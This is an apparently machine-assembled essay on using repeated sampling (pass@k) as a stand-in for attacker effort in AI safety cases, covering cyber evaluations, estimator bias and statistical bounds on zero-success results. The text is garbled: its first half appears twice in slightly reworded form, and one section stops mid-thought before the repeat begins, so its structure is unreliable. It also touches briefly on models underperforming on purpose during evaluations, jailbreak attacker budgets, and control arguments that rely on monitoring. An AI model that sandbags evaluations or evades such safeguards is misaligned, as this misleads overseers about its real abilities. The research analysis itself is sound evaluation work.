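# Repeated sampling from one prompt as a stand-in for attacker effort in AI safety arguments

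## Inability arguments and the role of repeated attempts

Before release, companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model does badly, the company can cite that as evidence that the release is safe. Testers usually run each task more than once, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may fail on one run and succeed on the next. They often report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds with the prompt and setup held fixed.

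As a rough measure of attacker effort, k leaves out much of what a determined person can do. A score that allows for ten tries seems to account for someone who tries again after a failure. But running one prompt many times doesn't imitate rewording the request, letting the model work for longer, connecting it to better tools, breaking the task into steps or training the model further. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Here, it is used to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

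### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. An inability argument holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. A control argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring to stop a system that might otherwise do harm. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers whose reliability the developer has established. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and to move through the others as their systems improved.

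Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and leave the novel ones mostly to monitoring after release, since nobody can list unseen attacks in advance. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. They say the developer must examine at least the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model too weak to help there is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere.

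A developer cannot test the model on a real power grid, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are test tasks where failure counts as evidence that the model would fail at the real harmful task. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The player has to get into a prepared computer system and retrieve a secret string of characters, the flag. Grading is easy because the player either has the flag or does not. The developer then sets a threshold for each set by measuring how people of known skill perform on it. The inference from the proxy tasks to the real task needs separate support from experts or experiments. Goemans and colleagues warn that this inference could fail if evaluators under commercial pressure pick tasks that the model happens to be bad at.

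The developer then runs the model on the proxy tasks and shows that its scores fall below the threshold. The model may work on its own, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so the template contains a separate claim that there was no under-elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing power or training. Under-elicitation means measuring less ability than the model would show to someone who tried harder or more skilfully. According to Goemans and colleagues, it can happen because testers put in too little effort or because the model underperforms on purpose. They tie the effort required to the sophistication of the attacker in the risk model.

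Clymer and colleagues reached much the same requirement from the attacker's side. They said testers must be "sufficiently competitive" with the eventual users at finding ways to cause harm. They thought this would be hard to justify and gave the example of scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. Testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task, so they have to argue that attackers will not do much better.

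Repeated attempts enter the argument here, somewhat informally. The template's discussion of elicitation covers prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but does not specify a number of attempts. A developer who runs each task k times therefore has to work out what kind of attacker k attempts represent.

### One task, ten runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a capture-the-flag challenge and a scaffold that lets it type commands and read the results. The evaluator starts ten runs with the same prompt, tools and token budget, which is the total amount of text the model may read and write during one run. In this procedure, called resampling, only the model's random choices of words or actions differ between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random those choices are. At the minimum temperature, the ten runs would tend to resemble one another,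 so the evaluator would learn less from repeating them.

Say two of the ten runs return the flag. The estimated per-attempt success rate, the probability that a single run succeeds, is then 20%. If the task is scored by whether any of the ten attempts worked, the evaluator marks it as solved. The flag also serves as a verifier, which is anything that lets the person running the model tell a successful attempt from a failed one. An attacker with these ten outputs needs a verifier to know which two to use.

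The simplest reason to run a task several times is that one run is a poor guide to what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff co-wrote the cyber template under the institute's earlier name, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model must attack in many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If AISI had run the second range only once, it would probably have recorded another failure.

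When a failed attempt takes little effort and leaves the target unchanged, attackers will retry, and a rare success can be enough, because an exploit that works once on a piece of software can often work again. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes tests by the security firm Irregular on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, while its average success rate was 59%. The number of scenarios solved at least once is closer to what a patient attacker cares about than the average success rate.

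OpenAI explicitly links attempts to effort in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It reports results by "attacker budget", and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. However, the attackers in that test adjust their strategy in response to the model's answers, so they are more flexible than someone resampling a fixed prompt.

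### How many attempts evaluators make

The number of attempts per task varies considerably across published evaluations. The UK and US government AI institutes made 10 in their joint test of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic made 30 for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, and OpenAI made 12 for its o3 and o4-mini system card. The table also includes AISI's cyber ranges, OpenAI's card for Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards.

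| Model and tester | Date | Test | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, UK and US institutes | December 2024 | Cyber tasks | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | February 2025 | Cyber tasks | 30 |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI | April 2025 | Capture-the-flag tasks | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI | 2026 | Cyber ranges | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 2026 | ExploitBench | 5 in each of two modes |
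| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 2026 | Firefox 147 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | ExploitBench | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | SRE-Bench | 1 and 4 |

The developers' own attempt counts have fallen, probably in part because the newer tasks are long and each run is expensive. The counts are also less informative than they might appear, because evaluators combine attempts in different ways. ExploitBench, for example, asks a model to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 flags for progress on each, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. OpenAI pools its five attempts, so a vulnerability earns credit for every flag that any attempt captured, and full credit if any attempt reached the final stage. Astra scored 100% on this measure. Anthropic computes its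 version of the percentage from three attempts picked at random out of the five. It also reports an average per attempt (11.80 flags in the standard mode) and the number of full successes, 222 in 410 runs. According to Anthropic, the benchmark's public leaderboard shows the highest level a model reached in three trials.

In the Firefox 147 test, which involves exploiting flaws in that version of the browser, Anthropic made five attempts from each of 50 starting points and reported that 245 of the 250 produced a working exploit. This 98% success rate is an average over attempts. A pass@5 score would be the share of starting points that yielded at least one exploit, and could only be equal or higher. OpenAI's SRE-Bench results are the most direct use of pass@k in either card. The benchmark tests whether a model can take apart compiled programs without their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of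 the challenges at pass@4, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI counted the text generated across all four attempts as the resources used.

For some of the hardest tests, neither company reports effort as a number of attempts. ExploitGym contains 869 real vulnerabilities for a model to turn into working attacks. Anthropic reports successes within two hours and within six, and OpenAI reports them by the amount of text the model produced. A single long run is also hard to express as a value of k. In another exercise, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and let it work with almost no guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

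### Where inability arguments still carry weight

The inability argument largely no longer holds for the strongest models on ordinary cyber tasks. AISI keeps a suite of narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flawed website, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one), which it describes as relatively low. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. Later models are stronger. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it, and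 judges that Astra has reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Both companies now depend on safeguards for these models, which is the shift from inability arguments to control arguments that Clymer and colleagues expected.

For weaker models, low measured ability can be part of the safety argument. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and gives it correspondingly lighter safeguards, like those on its older Opus models.

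The argument matters most, in our judgement, for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

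## Inability arguments and the role of repeated attempts

Before release, AI companies test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model does badly, the company can offer that as a reason to think the release is safe. Testers usually run each task more than once because a language model's output is partly random, so it may fail on one run and succeed on the next. They often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, with the prompt and setup held fixed.

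A determined attacker can reword the request, let the model work for longer, connect it to better tools, break the task into steps or train the model further, and running one prompt many times imitates none of these. The number of tries, k, can still seem like a rough measure of attacker effort, because someone who wants the model to do harm will try again after a failure. How much these omissions matter depends on how the score is used. This section concerns its use in arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

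### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could include in one. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards such as monitoring would stop a system that might otherwise do harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well although it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers whose reliability the developer has already established. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and move through the others as their systems improved.

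Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and leave the novel ones mostly to monitoring after release, since nobody can list unseen attacks in advance. For conventional attacks, the developer writes down risk models, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, performing as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer must examine at least the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help there is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere.

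A developer cannot test the model on a real power grid, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are test tasks where failure counts as evidence that the model would fail at the real harmful task. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player has to get into a prepared computer system and retrieve a secret string of characters, the flag. Grading is easy because the grader only has to check whether the player has the flag. The developer then sets a threshold on each set by finding out how people of known skill perform on it. The inference from the proxy to the real task needs its own support, from experts or from experiments. Goemans and colleagues point out that it could go wrong if, for example, evaluators under commercial pressure pick tasks that the model happens to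 be bad at.

The developer then evaluates the model on the proxy tasks and shows that the scores fall below the threshold. The model may work on its own, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so the template contains a separate claim that there was no under-elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing power or training. Under-elicitation means measuring less ability than the model would show to someone who tried harder or better. Goemans and colleagues say this can happen because testers put in too little effort or because the model underperforms on purpose. They tie the effort required of testers to the sophistication of the attacker in the risk model.

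Clymer and colleagues reached much the same requirement from the attacker's side: testers must be "sufficiently competitive" with the eventual users at finding ways to cause harm. They thought this would be hard to justify and gave the example of scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. Testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task, so they have to argue that attackers will not do much better.

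Repeated attempts enter the argument here, somewhat informally. The template's discussion of elicitation covers prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but does not specify a number of attempts. A developer who runs each task k times therefore has to work out what kind of attacker k attempts represent.

### One task, ten runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a capture-the-flag challenge and a scaffold that lets it type commands and read the results. The evaluator starts ten runs with the same prompt, tools and token budget (the total amount of text the model may read and write during one run). This is resampling, in which only the model's random choice of words or actions differs between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random those choices are. At the minimum temperature, the ten runs would tend to resemble one another, so the evaluator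 would learn less from repeating them.

If two of the ten runs return the flag, the estimated per-attempt success rate, the probability that a single run succeeds, is 20%. An evaluator who counts a task as solved when any of the ten attempts works would mark this one as solved. The flag also serves as a verifier, which is anything that lets the person running the model tell a successful attempt from a failed one. An attacker with ten outputs, two of which work, needs a verifier to know which two to use.

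The simplest reason to run a task several times is that one run is a poor guide to what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose staff co-wrote the cyber template when it had its earlier name, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model must attack in many steps. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If AISI had tried the second range only once, it would probably have recorded another failure.

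When a failed attempt takes few resources and leaves the target unchanged, attackers will retry, and a rare success can be all they need, because an exploit that works once on a piece of software can often work again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test by the security firm Irregular on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, a result closer to what matters to a patient attacker than its average success rate of 59%.

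OpenAI explicitly links attempts to effort in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It reports results by "attacker budget." With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. However, the attackers in that test adjust their strategy in response to the model's answers, so they are more flexible than someone resampling a fixed prompt.

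### How many attempts evaluators make

Published attempt counts vary a good deal. The UK and US government AI institutes made 10 attempts per task in their joint test of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports 30, and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini reports 12. The table also includes AISI's cyber ranges, OpenAI's card for Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards.

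| Model and tester | Date | Test | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, UK and US institutes | December 2024 | Cyber tasks | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | February 2025 | Cyber tasks | 30 |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI | April 2025 | Capture-the-flag tasks | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI | 2026 | Cyber ranges | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 2026 | ExploitBench | 5 in each of two modes |
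| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 2026 | Firefox 147 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | ExploitBench | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | SRE-Bench | 1 and 4 |

The developers' own attempt counts have fallen, probably in part because the newer tasks are long and each run is expensive. The counts alone are also not enough to compare results, because evaluators combine attempts in different ways. ExploitBench, for example, asks a model to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 flags for progress on each, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker likes. OpenAI pools its five attempts, giving a vulnerability credit for every flag that any attempt captured and full credit if any attempt fully succeeded. Astra scored 100% on this measure. Anthropic computes its version of that percentage from three attempts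 picked at random. It also reports the average per attempt (11.80 flags in the standard mode) and the number of full successes (222 in 410 runs). According to Anthropic, the benchmark's public leaderboard shows the highest level a model reached in three trials.

On Firefox 147, a test of exploiting flaws in that version of the browser, Anthropic made five attempts from each of 50 starting points and reported that 245 of the 250 attempts produced a working exploit, an average success rate of 98%. A pass@5 score would count the starting points that yielded at least one exploit, so it would be at least as high. OpenAI used pass@k more directly on SRE-Bench, a test of taking apart compiled programs without their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at pass@4, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured the resources used by counting the text generated across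 all four attempts.

For some of the hardest tests, Anthropic and OpenAI measure effort by time or amount of text rather than by number of attempts. On ExploitGym, which contains 869 real vulnerabilities for a model to turn into working attacks, Anthropic reports successes within two hours and within six, and OpenAI reports them by the amount of text the model produced. Another OpenAI exercise was a single long run, which is hard to express as a value of k. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and let it work with almost no guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the build lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

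### Where inability arguments still carry weight

The inability argument largely no longer holds for the strongest models on ordinary cyber tasks. AISI keeps a suite of narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flawed website, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, which it describes as relatively low. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. Later models are stronger. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it, and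 judges that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Both companies now rely on safeguards for these models, a shift from inability arguments to control arguments that Clymer and colleagues expected.

Low measured ability is part of the safety argument for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. Its system card describes it as significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and for that reason Anthropic gives it safeguards like those on two of its Opus models.

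Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably need inability arguments most. They cannot monitor copies on other people's machines and, as Goemans and colleagues note, cannot effectively take a model offline after release, so most control arguments don't apply. Clymer and colleagues also require the system to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and people could keep using a downloaded model indefinitely.

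Developers still make inability arguments for their strongest models, but at higher thresholds and in other fields. OpenAI's case that Astra falls short of Critical in biology follows the template closely. OpenAI chose four prediction tasks as proxies for designing dangerous organisms, set provisional thresholds with the help of outside experts, and in most cases also tested a version of the model without the usual refusals. The model missed all four thresholds. On three of the tasks, its best scores were 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. It also judged that the model could not yet run novel cyber operations entirely on its own.

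The basis for these judgements can be unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported that Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on its next model, and asked what results would have changed the company's verdict on cyber. The day after that model's release, Anthropic announced that a further threshold, for speeding up AI research, had been met, basing this on the progress it expected from future models.

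### Erring on the safe side

An inability argument needs a conservative proxy, meaning a measurement that is never lower than the success the real attacker would have. OpenAI aims for something like this when it scores refusals in its biology tests. Astra scored 63.33% on one set of 60 multiple-choice questions, but it declined to answer many of them, and an attacker might get past those refusals. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90.00%, above the 80% threshold.

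Scoring a model on its best of ten tries is more cautious than scoring it on one, and may be cautious enough for an attacker who will only submit the same prompt ten times. But OpenAI describes its evaluations as a "lower bound" on what the model can do, and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds could draw out more. Showing that a model cannot do something requires an upper bound. Pass@k is a conservative proxy only if attackers who use those other methods never have a higher chance of success than the reported figure.

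## What pass@k measures and what it can bound

If a single run succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A per-attempt success rate p of 1% gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. But evaluators have to estimate p from perhaps ten or thirty runs per task, which limits what the score can support even when the attacker only retries.

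### Estimating the score from a few runs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that estimating p as the fraction of successful runs and putting it into the formula gives a result that is biased downward. The formula flattens out as p rises, so an estimate of p that is too low lowers the score by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

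Chen and colleagues instead generate n runs, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then work out the chance that a random selection of k of those runs would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports pass@12 computed from 16 runs. Suppose one of the 16 runs on a task succeeds. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 runs from 16, and 455 of them leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. The biased method would have given 1 − (15/16)^12 ≈ 0.54.

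An unbiased estimator is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. With no successes in the 16 runs the estimate would have been 0, and with two it would have been 0.95. At 95% confidence, one success in 16 is compatible with per-attempt success rates from about 0.2% to 30%, or pass@12 values from 2% to 99%. These errors partly cancel across a large benchmark. Chen and colleagues averaged over 164 programming problems and used 200 runs on each to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. But a safety argument may depend on a handful of tasks, and evaluators often make only k runs on each, so n equals k and the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1.

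### What has to stay fixed

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, write that this requires an evaluator to hold constant the benchmark, the prompt, the sampling settings, the resource limit, the rule for extracting an answer and the scorer. A different token budget or scaffold gives a different p, so a pass@k score doesn't directly measure how the same model performs in another setup.

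Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one small version of Codex, their code-writing model, did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who picks the best temperature for a single try and then computes pass@100 at that temperature will understate what an attacker could get by raising it. Varying the prompt can also raise pass@k. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised pass@100 on a set of Python problems from 0.82 to 0.90 by varying the instructions.

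Pass@k treats attempts as independent, so it leaves out learning from failure. Most human attackers would read the output of a failed attempt before trying again. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that their analysis excludes methods where one attempt depends on the last, such as repairing code after an error message or adapting a jailbreak to the model's replies.

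Runs can also fail for a shared reason. If a download the task needs is unavailable on the day of the test, all ten runs fail, and the evaluator learns about as much as from one run.

### What an average hides

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its tasks, and very different sets of tasks can have the same average. If a model has a 1% success rate on every task in a benchmark, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. If on another benchmark it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 1%.

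The lopsided benchmark looks far more reassuring by pass@100, even though it contains a task that the model does every time. An attacker who wants that task done needs only one attempt. A safety argument therefore usually needs the per-task counts.

Real tasks vary about this much. Chen and colleagues presented three HumanEval problems on which Codex's per-attempt success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. After ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. The average, 63%, describes none of the three well. After a hundred attempts, at least one success is nearly certain on the first two problems and 39% likely on the third.

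### Why growth in k is slow

The spread between tasks also determines how the score grows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with up to 10,000 samples per problem, on models that are now old and weak. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the mathematics problems in MATH. But every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples.

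Brown and colleagues found that, for most models and tasks, the logarithm of the share solved approximately follows a power law in k, the number of attempts. Once a model has solved most of the tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore cuts the unsolved share by roughly the same factor. The fit was poor for one model on formal proofs.

The power law seems odd at first because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single task is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline on individual problems and the power law only in the average across problems.

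They attribute this to some tasks having extremely low success rates. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with rates well above 1/k, so the unsolved ones are mainly those with lower rates. How quickly the unsolved share shrinks depends on how many tasks have success rates such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of per-task rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large k the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power-law decline in the unsolved share also implies a density of this form near zero.

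If b = 0.3 and the density 0.3 × p^(−0.7) holds over the whole range from 0 to 1, the average per-attempt success rate is 23%. If every task had that rate, 7% would remain unsolved after ten attempts and practically none after a hundred. When the rates instead vary across tasks according to this density, 44% remain unsolved after ten attempts, 23% after a hundred and 11% after a thousand.

Schaeffer and colleagues also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception. In data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts, the success rate against this model rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded at least once within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average.

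Wei and colleagues ran an open-weight model on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges and found diminishing returns as k rose from 1 to 10. An evaluator who sees such a curve flatten could underestimate what further attempts would add. Under a power law, the gains continue for as long as the attacker keeps multiplying the number of attempts, and a curve that stops at k = 10 cannot show whether the model is unable to solve the remaining tasks or solves them only rarely. The slope may also change between models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study of how training compute affects benchmark scores, found power-law growth on HumanEval, with a steeper slope for models trained with more compute. If this holds for dangerous tasks, a slope measured on last year's model would understate what resampling adds for this year's.

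### Predicting many attempts from few

Evaluators want to predict pass@1,000 from a few dozen runs. They have usually plotted the score against k on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the plot all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. They add that the scores may follow a power law only at large k, in which case the line fits the wrong part of the curve. In their tests, the line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

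They instead assume that per-task success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and fit it directly to the counts of successes and failures. They also take more samples from hard tasks by always sampling next from the task with the fewest successes so far. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the tasks with success rates near zero, and it hardly matters whether an easy task succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. With a total of 10,000 samples spread over 100 to 200 problems, they predicted the results of taking 10,000 samples per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. They could not check rates below about 1 in 10,000, and they point out that frontier developers need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher.

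Singh and Singh worked out how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed curve. If an evaluator makes n runs on each task and counts how many tasks had no successes, one success and so on, those counts determine the average pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, they are generally compatible with a range of values. For example, a task with a success rate of 0.1% fails all 16 runs 98% of the time, so it looks almost the same as an impossible one. Adding more tasks makes the counts more precise, but only more runs per task can reduce this ambiguity.

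The range can be very wide. Singh and Singh used the 10,000-sample data from Brown and colleagues to test what 16 runs per task could establish about 1,000 attempts, even with unlimited tasks of the same kind. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anything from 0.003% to 7.6%, and in the full data it was 3.1%. On CodeContests, the unsolved share could be anything from 50% to 78%, so pass@1,000 could be anywhere between 22% and 50%. With 64 runs per task, both ranges shrank almost to a single value.

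They also tested the beta approach on four combinations of model and benchmark. On three of them it predicted too many unsolved problems, for example 8.7% against about 6.6% for Llama-3-8B on MATH. In a safety argument this is the dangerous direction of error, because it understates the attacker's success. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted far too few. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a single smooth curve missed this pattern. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several beta distributions, which could in principle represent an isolated group of hard problems, but it would still need enough runs to detect one.

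### What zero successes prove

The result a developer most wants to report is that the model never succeeded. If the true rate is p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a success more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 30 failed runs the bound is 9.5% per attempt.

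A bound on one attempt can leave a great deal of room over many, as the table shows for a single task.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound over 10 attempts | Upper bound over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.30% | 26% |
| 58,404 | 0.0051% | 0.051% | 5% |

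Even after 30 failures, an attacker who tries 1,000 times could still be almost certain to succeed, and the model's per-attempt rate could be far below 9.5%. At a rate of 0.3%, an evaluator who tries 30 times sees only failures 91% of the time, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times succeeds at least once 95% of the time.

An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker, and fails every time, can only put an upper bound of 95% on the attacker's chance of success. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 58 times as many runs as the attacker will make, or about 58,000 failed runs for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts. At the cap of 2.5 million tokens that AISI sets for its narrow cyber tasks, those runs could use up to 146 billion tokens on one task. A pass@k of zero at small k is therefore weak evidence even about an attacker who only resamples.

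These bounds apply to published results. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the newest models solved 55% of a private set of capture-the-flag tasks at least once in ten attempts. They may also be able to solve some of the other 45%, because ten failures on a task are consistent with a per-attempt success rate of up to 26%.

Pooling results across tasks tightens the bound on a model's average success rate, but not on its rate for any one task. Suppose a model fails 30 times on each of 40 tasks. The 1,200 failures bound its average success rate at about 0.25%. But a model that succeeds 9.5% of the time on one task and never on the other 39 has an average of 0.24%, which is within the bound. An attacker can choose that one task, and the evaluator has only 30 runs on it.

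Whether the true success rate is probably much lower than the upper bound depends on what the evaluator believed before testing. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which concerns when to let an AI agent act without human approval, does a calculation of this kind for an agent's errors. If every error rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, then after ten clean runs the chance of an error on the eleventh is 1 in 12. Under the same assumption about an attack's success rate, an attack that has failed 30 times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 further attempts.

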